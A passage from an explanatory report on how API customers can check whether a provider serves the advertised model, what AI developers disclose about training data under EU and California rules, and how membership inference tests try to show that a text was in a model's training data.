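Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would fall if the positions were evenly spread. Answers that bunch towards the unpredictable end suggest that another model wrote them.

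The test often caught 4-bit versions of three small models but mostly missed 8-bit versions. On live services, it found clear differences in Llama 3.2 3B at two hosts, Nebius and Novita. It also avoided a false alarm raised by the MMD test, which always rejected Mistral 7B as served by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models. The only problem was a missing space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one place to the left, so few positions matched. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test rejected the model only about 21% of the time.

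A customer who only wants to know whether a model has changed doesn't need its weights and can compare the API's current outputs with its past ones. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. If the probability of a word falls from 62% to 60%, the change is immediately visible in the log probability, but detecting it from the chosen words alone would take thousands of requests.

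Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" every hour, ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. These fluctuate, so the researchers average them over many requests and compare the averages from two periods. In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on one example. It performed poorly on LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes.

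Researchers monitored 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which made up about four-fifths of the endpoints. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Some of the 37 may have been changes to chips or software, which the method cannot distinguish from new weights. When the researchers asked companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

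Log probabilities are often unavailable. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, come close to the same sensitivity with text alone. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the most probable reply. They then use a very low temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into picking a token. The odds of one token over the other are

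odds = e^(d/T)

where d is the gap between the two tokens' scores and T is the temperature. With a perfect tie, d is 0 and the odds are even. Suppose a slight change to the weights makes the gap 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds become 1.01 to 1, and a customer would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, they become about 22,000 to 1, and one of the two replies practically disappears.

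The customer finds border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one reply. The researchers found at least one border input on about three-quarters of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. In January 2026 the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

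| Test | What the customer needs | Cost | Smallest change it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, and answers from a trusted reference | Under $1 per audit in 2024; $146 a year if run hourly | 8-bit quantization; brief fine-tuning |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, and the model's weights | 100 API answers and 10,000 local ones per audit | 4-bit quantization, some of the time; brief fine-tuning |
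| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year if run hourly | One step of fine-tuning |
| Border inputs | Text, and control of the temperature | $2.20 a year if run hourly | One step of fine-tuning, most of the time |

The yearly figures are estimates at GPT-4.1 prices and leave out the customer's own computing.

### Noticing a change and naming the model

Monitoring an API for changes does not show a customer whether it was running the right model to begin with. If a host has served the same cheap substitute since the first day, the results will look stable.

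Fingerprinting is a way to identify a model. A tool called LLMmap sends the model a set of chosen questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a database of known models. It was designed to ignore small changes, so that a slightly updated Llama would still count as Llama. This makes it a poor way to detect quantization. It also can identify only the models in its database.

Text classifiers can tell some models apart by style alone. Cai and colleagues note that earlier classifiers distinguished model families with about 98% accuracy. But when they trained similar classifiers to distinguish models from their own 8-bit versions, accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. They also asked the models to identify themselves. At best, the answers gave a family name and a developer. Answers about size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could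 make a model claim to be something else.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a newer method that prompts models to generate random content, then uses the replies to identify a substitute and estimate what share of requests it receives. A small pilot predicts how many queries the audit will need. The method is useful for gateways, where the customer may want to know which substitute is answering and how often.

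### An audit of resellers

Some resellers offer GPT-5 or Gemini at a discount, or in countries where the developer doesn't sell it, without documenting how they get access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs and identifies 17 that were used in 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. If a reseller supplied the wrong model, the findings a paper attributes to GPT-5 may describe another model.

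The researchers examined three resellers closely and fingerprinted eight models at each, 24 endpoints in all. Eleven endpoints (46%) failed because their answers most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but less closely than they should have.

Fingerprinting errors are unlikely to explain most of these failures. Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints they built, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 such endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average. But the real resellers may have used settings that the trial did not cover, so the true error rate could be higher.

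Some mismatches look more suspicious than others. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model that is much cheaper to run. But one reseller's GPT-5 mini matched the full GPT-5, and another's GPT-4o mini matched the larger GPT-4o. A reseller has little to gain from supplying a more expensive model, so these two mismatches may be due to routing mistakes or errors in the test.

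According to Zhang and colleagues, lower scores show that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, but not why. A fingerprint that matches another specific model is evidence of substitution, though not proof. Neither result shows that the reseller intended to deceive anyone, since its own supplier could have made the swap. The researchers still call a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim". They say the phrase does not imply intent, but many readers will probably think it does.

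In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the fingerprint at all three resellers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their customers were getting worse answers, but the cause could have been an added prompt, a changed setting or a substitute model that fingerprinting failed to detect.

A different model can also score about the same as the real one on some tests. One reseller's GPT-4o mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%, so a customer who checked only those scores would probably have suspected nothing. The gap was much wider on competition mathematics, where GPT-4o mini scored 14.44% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33%.

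### When only some requests go elsewhere

A host could send most requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. Suppose it diverts 10% at random and a customer collects 50 answers. The chance that none of them comes from the substitute is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. If the host diverts only 1%, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60%. The customer would then need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of including even one from the substitute.

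A customer may not recognise a substitute model's answer even when the sample contains one. If a test can recognise 30% of the substitute's answers and the host diverts 10% of requests, only 3% of all answers will be recognisable as the substitute's. The chance that 50 answers include none of these is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. These calculations assume that each request has the same chance of diversion. A host that switches models only at busy times could pass any test run at a quiet time. Accidental faults can also be uneven. When Anthropic misrouted requests in August 2025, the fault affected some users repeatedly and many not at all.

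Partial substitution is especially hard to catch with MMD because it compares averages. If a share s of the answers comes from a substitute R, then

MMD(P, Q) = s² × MMD(P, R)

If 10% of answers come from the substitute, the discrepancy is only 1% of what it would be if all of them did. At 20%, it is 4%. Cai and colleagues found the same weakness when they mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit versions of the same models. With 20% substitution, the test did no better than chance.

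### Honest hosts with different settings

Hosts choose their own default temperature, repetition penalty and system prompt, often without documenting them. A host with exactly the right weights can therefore fail a test because the customer's reference uses different settings.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. Its null hypothesis is that the advertised model produced the answers under any one of a range of honest settings. The customer scores every answer with its own copy of the weights:

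z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer's surprise is the sum of the negative log probabilities of its tokens, so it is high when the wording is improbable for that model. The customer then finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch average closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of the host's settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. Individual answers from a substitute model may still stand out. The customer counts the answers with a z above 3 and compares the total with a threshold based on 16 to 19 honest configurations.

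On 26 endpoints that the company judged honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit used 200 requests, cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. The company also simulated partial substitution by mixing in answers from other models, and tested 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings. When 10% of the answers were substituted, the median detection rate was 99%, and the rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations. At 5%, the detection rate ranged from zero to 96%.

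The test did worst at detecting Qwen3.6-27B as a substitute for the newer Qwen3.8-27B. With ordinary user settings and 10% substitution, it caught the older model 69% of the time when one host served it, but never when the developer's own platform did. Even at 25% substitution, it caught the older model on the developer's platform only 7% of the time. How a host runs a substitute can therefore affect detection as much as which substitute it chooses.

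The company also recalibrated the MMD and uniformity tests to accept the same range of honest settings. In the main comparison, neither test ever caught a 10% substitution. Adapting the tests to the company's request limit may have weakened them, but a separate check closer to the original MMD procedure also caught nothing.

Without such recalibration, tests can produce false accusations. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, argue that a provider's system prompt can change a model's text enough to make it look like another model. They identify models by which tools they use, such as search or a calculator, because they believe training fixes these habits more firmly than style. When a provider added a system prompt, their test wrongly flagged the advertised model as a substitute 7% of the time, compared with 67% for model equality testing and 53% for the uniformity test. *AgentProv*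 reports that the tool-based test caught every substitution across 630 pairs of models, but it only works on APIs that let the model use tools.

In both studies, the researchers compared their own test with its rivals under conditions they chose, so independent trials could well show smaller gaps between the tests. Still, both studies suggest that a customer who uses one strict reference risks accusing honest hosts, but that allowing for many honest settings can leave the customer unable to catch a dishonest one.

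### Closed models and determined providers

Customers of closed models such as Claude and GPT-5 have no independent copy to test against, because only the developer and any hosts it authorises hold the weights. They can compare a reseller's outputs with those of the developer's official API, as Zhang and colleagues did, or compare the official API's current outputs with its earlier ones. Neither comparison can show that the official API runs the model described in the developer's safety report. No changes were detected on OpenAI's endpoints, which suggests that those models were stable but does not show which models they were.

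A dishonest provider might also treat audit requests differently from ordinary ones. The uniformity test makes this harder because its prompts come from real conversations and it sends each one only once. But Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider who knows how it works.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method lets users reliably catch a provider determined to substitute another model across all kinds of API. They considered log probabilities the best evidence available from software, but a provider can stop returning them. Small changes to an API can also prevent some tests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for the change. Cai and colleagues saw more promise in hardware that can attest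 to the software it has loaded, but this needs the provider's cooperation.

Tests have improved considerably since then, but none of the later studies shows that a test would work against a provider who understood it and tried to defeat it, so Cai and colleagues' main conclusion still holds. The tests are more useful for detecting accidental faults and careless cost-cutting, where the host is not trying to evade an audit. A customer who saves a sample of answers when first choosing a model can test later answers against it and ask the host to explain if the test finds a difference.

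## What do developers disclose about training data, and what must they disclose?

A customer who knows which model is answering still depends on the developer to learn what data it was trained on. Developers have usually said little about this. Since August 2025, EU law has required them to publish a summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many kinds of task.

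### What a reader can learn about GPT-5.2

OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, more than a million hours of audio and between 10,000 and a million hours of video. Some of the text came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI also crawled the web itself from about 2018 to August 2025. It names its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners know which one to block. Other training data came from earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and from professionals who created examples of their work.

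A novelist could read all seven pages without finding out whether OpenAI used her books. OpenAI lists the kinds of site it crawled, such as "document-hosting and sharing services", but names no individual websites. It does not say which of Common Crawl's many editions it used, or name the private datasets it got from other companies. It gives the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion" tokens, which is the top band on the form, so a developer would tick the same box for 11 trillion as for 100 trillion.

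Some answers are easy to misread. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained the model on users' interactions with that model, but in the next answer it says it may use conversations from other products, such as ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. On whether the developer has licensed data from rightsholders, the official form offers only "Yes" and "No". OpenAI added and ticked an "Other" box, and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

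The summary applies to GPT-5.2 "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI put the model on the EU market in December 2025 and changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant two months later. A reader cannot tell whether that change involved new training data.

OpenAI used to disclose more about its training data. Heffernan's *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type* relays figures from the company's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early language model. Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix. That data came from 41 monthly crawls between 2016 and 2019 and contained 410 billion tokens after filtering. An outsider could therefore look up whether a page was in those crawls, but not whether it had survived the filter.

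### Datasheets and open data

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every dataset should come with a document explaining who made it and why, what it contains, how it was collected, and which uses suit it. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. A datasheet for a collection of news articles could list the newspapers covered and describe which articles the collectors removed. But each datasheet describes only one dataset, so someone who wanted to understand a model trained on hundreds of them would also need to know how much of each the developer used.

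A few developers publish the data itself. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, offers the training text of its OLMo models for download, so a researcher who suspects that an exam question was in a model's training data can search for it. Outsiders can also find problems that a summary would probably omit. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, cite child sexual abuse material that researchers found in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. The public knows about it only because researchers could inspect the dataset.

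### How companies score on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies tell the public. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions worth one point each. Thirty-four questions concern the resources used to build a model, and 20 of those are about data. One of the data questions asks for the five largest sources of licensed data. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost 10 points.

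The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, often made the old ones stricter, and kept only nine as they were. They also scored DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

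The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This matters because companies had often published information for the first time in those reports. In 2025 the researchers had to compile six companies' reports themselves from public documents.

Some disclosures did disappear. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14, though the new questions make it hard to tell how much of either drop reflects greater secrecy.

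Companies scored lowest on disclosing the resources used to build their models. IBM earned all 34 points, but the median company earned 6. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most 3 each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so buyers could not rule out that the model had memorized answers. The index covered each company's main model as of May 2025, before the EU requirement began.

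### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that give their models away, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished system looks up while answering a question.

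The Commission asks for different amounts of detail about different kinds of data:

| Source of data | What the provider has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
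| Websites the provider crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Which of the provider's products it came from |
| Text or images generated by AI | The names of models on the market; some information about any others |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the provider used. At most 33 datasets of each type can exceed that threshold, so the list will be short even if the provider used thousands.

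A developer that used content from 2 million domains would have to list 200,000 of them. Smaller companies can stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A small website would probably still not be listed, because the Commission ranks domains by how much content the developer took from them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a site that is missing from the list.

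Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that the rule on domains left unclear how to measure the size of the content and whether to rank domains separately for text, images and so on, or all together. Parts of the Commission's notice refer to a summary in "narrative form", which may encourage companies to describe their sources in general terms. But the form gives "example.com" as a sample entry and suggests supplying the list as a downloadable file. OpenAI's description of kinds of site does not appear to meet that instruction, although it is for the EU's AI Office and the courts to decide whether it complies.

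For a model released since August 2, 2025, the provider has to publish the training-data summary by the day the model goes on the EU market. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why they can't reasonably get the information. If training on additional data would change the summary, the provider has to update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warns that companies could present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

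The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules, including through fines, on August 2, 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated July 30, three days before that and more than seven months after the model went on sale in the EU.

### The quality of the EU summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by January 12, 2026, and found five. Major developers had released new models by then, but none had published a summary.

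The researchers, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and from Mozilla, developed 242 measures of quality. They group these under transparency, which includes whether the information is clear and complete, and usefulness, which includes whether people can find and understand it. Data scraped from the web has 46 measures, the most of any data source.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on August 7. The lab's current list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes 80 summaries, of which it has graded 64. Small developers that favour openness did best, and the largest companies mostly got Cs and Ds:

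| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

In August, the lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which edition, and Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners could not block it by name. Some wording was evasive. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, so a reader cannot tell whether it did. The lab also had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

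The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it believes need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. It calls this list preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may not be violations, since the Commission lets one summary cover several models if the contents would be identical. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but it has now also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

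The grades reflect the lab's view of what a good summary should contain, and the AI Office may be more lenient. The graders also have no access to most developers' data, so a well-written summary that left out an important source could still get a high mark.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have offered to the public since January 2022, so it already applies to many models whose developers have until 2027 to comply with the EU's rules. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the exemptions, which include systems built solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

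California requires developers to post a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data, whether the data contain personal information, and when the developer first used the datasets. California also asks directly whether the datasets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, a question that is not on the EU form. But developers can answer several of the questions with a yes or no, and they don't have to list the websites they crawled. The law does not define how detailed a high-level summary has to be.

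xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech and threatens its intellectual property. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces part of his reasoning. US courts give governments more room to require factual statements in a commercial setting than elsewhere. Bernal concluded that AB 2013 probably falls into that category, because information about training data helps people choose between AI models. xAI had also argued that California was trying to influence the opinions its models express, but he found nothing in the law to support this.

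xAI appealed. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported in May that the company called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". California replied in July that the law serves an important public interest, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. At a hearing on November 18, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and brought up recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so xAI could lose it and still argue later that the law is unconstitutional.

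### What a copyright case uncovered

A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and require its employees to testify under oath. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors, a US court found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. According to Heffernan, Anthropic downloaded them between January 2021 and July 2022 from collections that included Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion.

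Anthropic's voluntary disclosures would have given readers little chance of discovering this, since the company scored at most 3 out of 34 for disclosing the resources behind its models. Developers often say that they train on "publicly available" data, but that does not establish whether they had permission to use it. The European Commission warns in its notice that data that is free to download may still be subject to other people's rights.

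The court's finding covers what Anthropic downloaded but does not show which books were used to train which version of Claude. Lawsuits are also slow and usually reveal only what is relevant to the people suing. Once a company settles, the search for further evidence normally stops.

Lawsuits are still a necessary source of information, even with the new EU summaries. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current AI lawsuits. Reddit, for instance, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no information in Anthropic's summaries about which sites the company had scraped.

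### Reasons for withholding

Developers spend heavily on choosing, mixing and cleaning their data, and a competitor that knew how they did it could copy the result without paying for the failed experiments. This is a good argument for keeping exact proportions and cleaning methods secret, which is why the Commission left both off its form. It is less convincing as an argument for withholding the names of websites, since competitors crawl much of the same web. Whitmer and Rashkovich compare AB 2013 to a law requiring a list of ingredients, which a food company can supply without giving away the recipe. A ranked list of domains would reveal somewhat more than a list of ingredients, because it would show which sites a developer relied on most.

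IBM's perfect score on resources suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand this information before they buy. The four companies in the index that focus on business customers averaged about five times as many points for resources as the others. A developer of consumer chatbots may gain less from disclosure.

Disclosure can also invite lawsuits. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that the EU may inadvertently create legal risks for developers by making them describe their sources. In the EU, rightsholders have to prove that a company used their work, and the AI Office will not check individual works for them, so a developer that withholds its sources makes claims against it harder to prove. This explains much of the secrecy, but it is a weak justification,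 because the Commission designed the summaries partly to help people enforce their rights.

Developers have a reasonable complaint if only some of them comply. The first to publish a full list of websites could face lawsuits that its competitors avoid. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers held back their summaries in a "game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish first. If the AI Office made all developers publish their lists at the same time, none would be singled out for going first.

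Training data may contain people's names, addresses and medical details, which is a strong reason not to publish them but does little to justify being vague about the kinds of personal data used. The UK's data protection regulator examined ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and criticised statements such as "training data may incidentally include personal data". According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the regulator also found that companies gave too little information about the categories of personal data they used. All ten have made improvements or promised to.

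Disclosing sources also creates a security risk, because someone who knew which websites a developer relied on could plant false or harmful text there before the next crawl. Publishing the list after training protects the model already trained, but later models may still be exposed because developers often return to the same sites. Developers could reduce the risk by giving vetted researchers the full list and publishing a less detailed one. The transparency index already gives companies a point for disclosing whether a third party has direct access to their data.

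### What developers may not know themselves

Even a developer willing to publish everything might not be able to give a complete account. Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl captured 2.16 billion pages, according to Heffernan, and no company could have people check them all, so software filters out poor pages and removes duplicates. The developer can keep the address of every remaining page, but an address does not show who wrote the text or whether the site had permission to post it. If someone copies a newspaper article onto a forum, the developer's records will list it as a forum page. A newspaper whose domain is missing from the list therefore cannot conclude that the developer used none of its articles.

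Developers also buy bundled data from brokers, who may combine material from many smaller suppliers. The developer may know only the broker's name and the contract's description of the contents. The Commission accepts that some details will be missing even for public datasets, and tells providers to write "not known" if they can't establish when the data was collected.

Training data can include text generated by other models, whose own training data may have shaped that text. OpenAI used GPT-5 and older models to produce training data for GPT-5.2, along with "specialized internal and third-party models" that it does not name. OpenAI can check its records for its own models, but it may know little more than the public does about another company's model. The Commission asks for a description of the data behind such models only "if known". Web crawls now also pick up unlabelled AI-generated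 text, so a developer may be training on another model's output without realising it.

A company that admits it lacks information should not look worse than one that conceals the gap. Wan and colleagues now give a company the point if it says it doesn't have the information and names the party that does. Readers can then distinguish some cases of ignorance from secrecy, and they know whom to ask next.

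## Can training data be inferred from the finished model?

A novelist who can't find her books in a developer's summary of its training data could examine the model itself. Asking it about the plot isn't enough, because it could have learned the plot from a Wikipedia page. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) mentions writers who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise one of their books. Researchers use two better methods: membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular text was in the training data, and extraction, an attempt to make the model reproduce the text.

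### How membership inference works

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues gave an early statement of the problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). An outsider who has a record and can query a model must decide whether the record was in the model's training data. They studied models that sort records into categories. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

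With a language model, the test starts from the fact that training raises the probability of the training text. The tester measures the model's loss on a passage, which is the average surprise per token (its negative log probability). A low loss is a hint of membership, but a weak one, because a nursery rhyme or a standard legal clause is easy to predict anyway. The tester can allow for this by subtracting the loss of a reference model, ideally one that learned from similar text but not from this passage:

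score = loss of the tested model − loss of the reference model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a 100-token passage from the novel the tested model's loss is 2.50 per token and the reference model's is 2.55. The score is −0.05, which means that the tested model gives the whole passage e⁵, or about 150, times the probability that the reference model gives it. The passage may have been in the training data, or the tested model may simply be better at predicting novels. The tester therefore sets a threshold using scores for other texts that are known to be in the training data (members) or not (non-members). The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags.

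A test with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a test flags 5% of members (texts that were in the training data) and 1% of non-members, and the tester applies it to 10,000 texts, of which 100 are members. It flags 5 members and 99 non-members, so only about 5% of its alarms are correct. If half of the texts were members, 83% of the alarms would be correct. An outsider usually doesn't know what share of the texts are members.

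More powerful tests use many reference models. The tester trains some with the passage and some without it, records the loss of each, and calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = p(observed loss | trained with the text) / p(observed loss | trained without it)

For example, the loss on a passage might average 2.4 in models trained with it and 2.5 in models trained without it, and be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the tested model's loss is 2.3, that result is about 4.5 times as likely if the model was trained on the passage. If one text in a hundred was in the training data, this result raises the probability that the passage was included from 1% to about 4%.

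### Early results that misled

Researchers usually summarise such tests with the AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to have been in the training data than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Several early studies of language models reported AUCs above 0.7.

To measure a false-positive rate, those researchers needed texts that were certainly not in the training data, and many chose texts published after the model's cutoff date. Duan, Suri and colleagues showed how much this choice could matter in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They tested five methods on Pythia, a family of open models with a public training set and held-out texts from the same sources. On models of 160 million to 12 billion weights, no method scored above 0.6 on any type of text except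 computer code.

They then replaced the held-out Wikipedia articles with ones created in or after August 2023, while the members all dated from before March 2020. The best score on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The model and the members were of the same kind as before, but the test could now benefit from any difference between 2023 articles and older ones, such as new names and events. On average, the older held-out articles shared over 30% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, compared with 13.9% for the newer ones.

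Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the near-chance results. Developers typically train on enormous collections and use each text about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Texts also overlap because people quote each other and reuse stock phrases, so an article held out of training may contain sentences that the model trained on.

This overlap makes it unclear what a tester should count as a member. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in a training text with a random one, the tests flagged the altered text even less often than texts the model had never trained on. A novelist would still consider a chapter hers after one word was changed. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that their tests often made the opposite error, flagging non-members that closely resembled a member. They point out that a company accused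 in court could demonstrate these mistakes to discredit the auditor.

### Stronger tests

Duan and colleagues' results left open whether better methods would succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used far more computing power. They trained over 4,000 models and ran one of the most powerful likelihood-ratio tests, with 128 reference models for each model size. They trained each reference model on a random half of the available texts, so they could compare the loss on any given text between models trained with it and models trained without it. They used each text once in training and matched the amount of data to the size of the model, as developers often do.

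| Weights (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The test clearly beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to test, which surprised the researchers. Repeating the training data made more difference. Training a 44-million-weight model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. A text that appears on hundreds of websites is therefore probably easier to detect than one that appears once, unless the developer removes the duplicates.

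Even among the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in the 140-million-weight model's training data, 287 were not. Half of all the texts in that experiment were in the training data. If only one in a hundred had been, only about 2% of the texts flagged at the same threshold would have been in the training data.

Unlike outsiders, Hayes and colleagues knew the model's design and training procedure and could draw texts from the collection used to train it. Nobody outside OpenAI has the knowledge or resources to train 128 reference models for GPT-5. The researchers regard their results as an upper limit on how well outsiders' tests, which need less computation, can perform. But their largest model had about a billion weights, so the exact scores may not carry over to much larger ones.

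A large publisher may have a better chance than a novelist with one chapter of showing that a model was trained on its work. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference tests work on language models, but only when the tester combines the scores of many documents. If training shifts a document's score by a tenth of the normal variation between documents, the shift is far too small to classify one document. But the average of 1,000 independent documents has only 1/√1000, or about 3%, of the variation of a single score, so the same shift is more than three times the random variation in the average. Averaging reduces only random error, however. If the publisher compares its old articles with new ones, the difference in dates will affect the whole average, and a larger sample will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

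### Why a score is not proof

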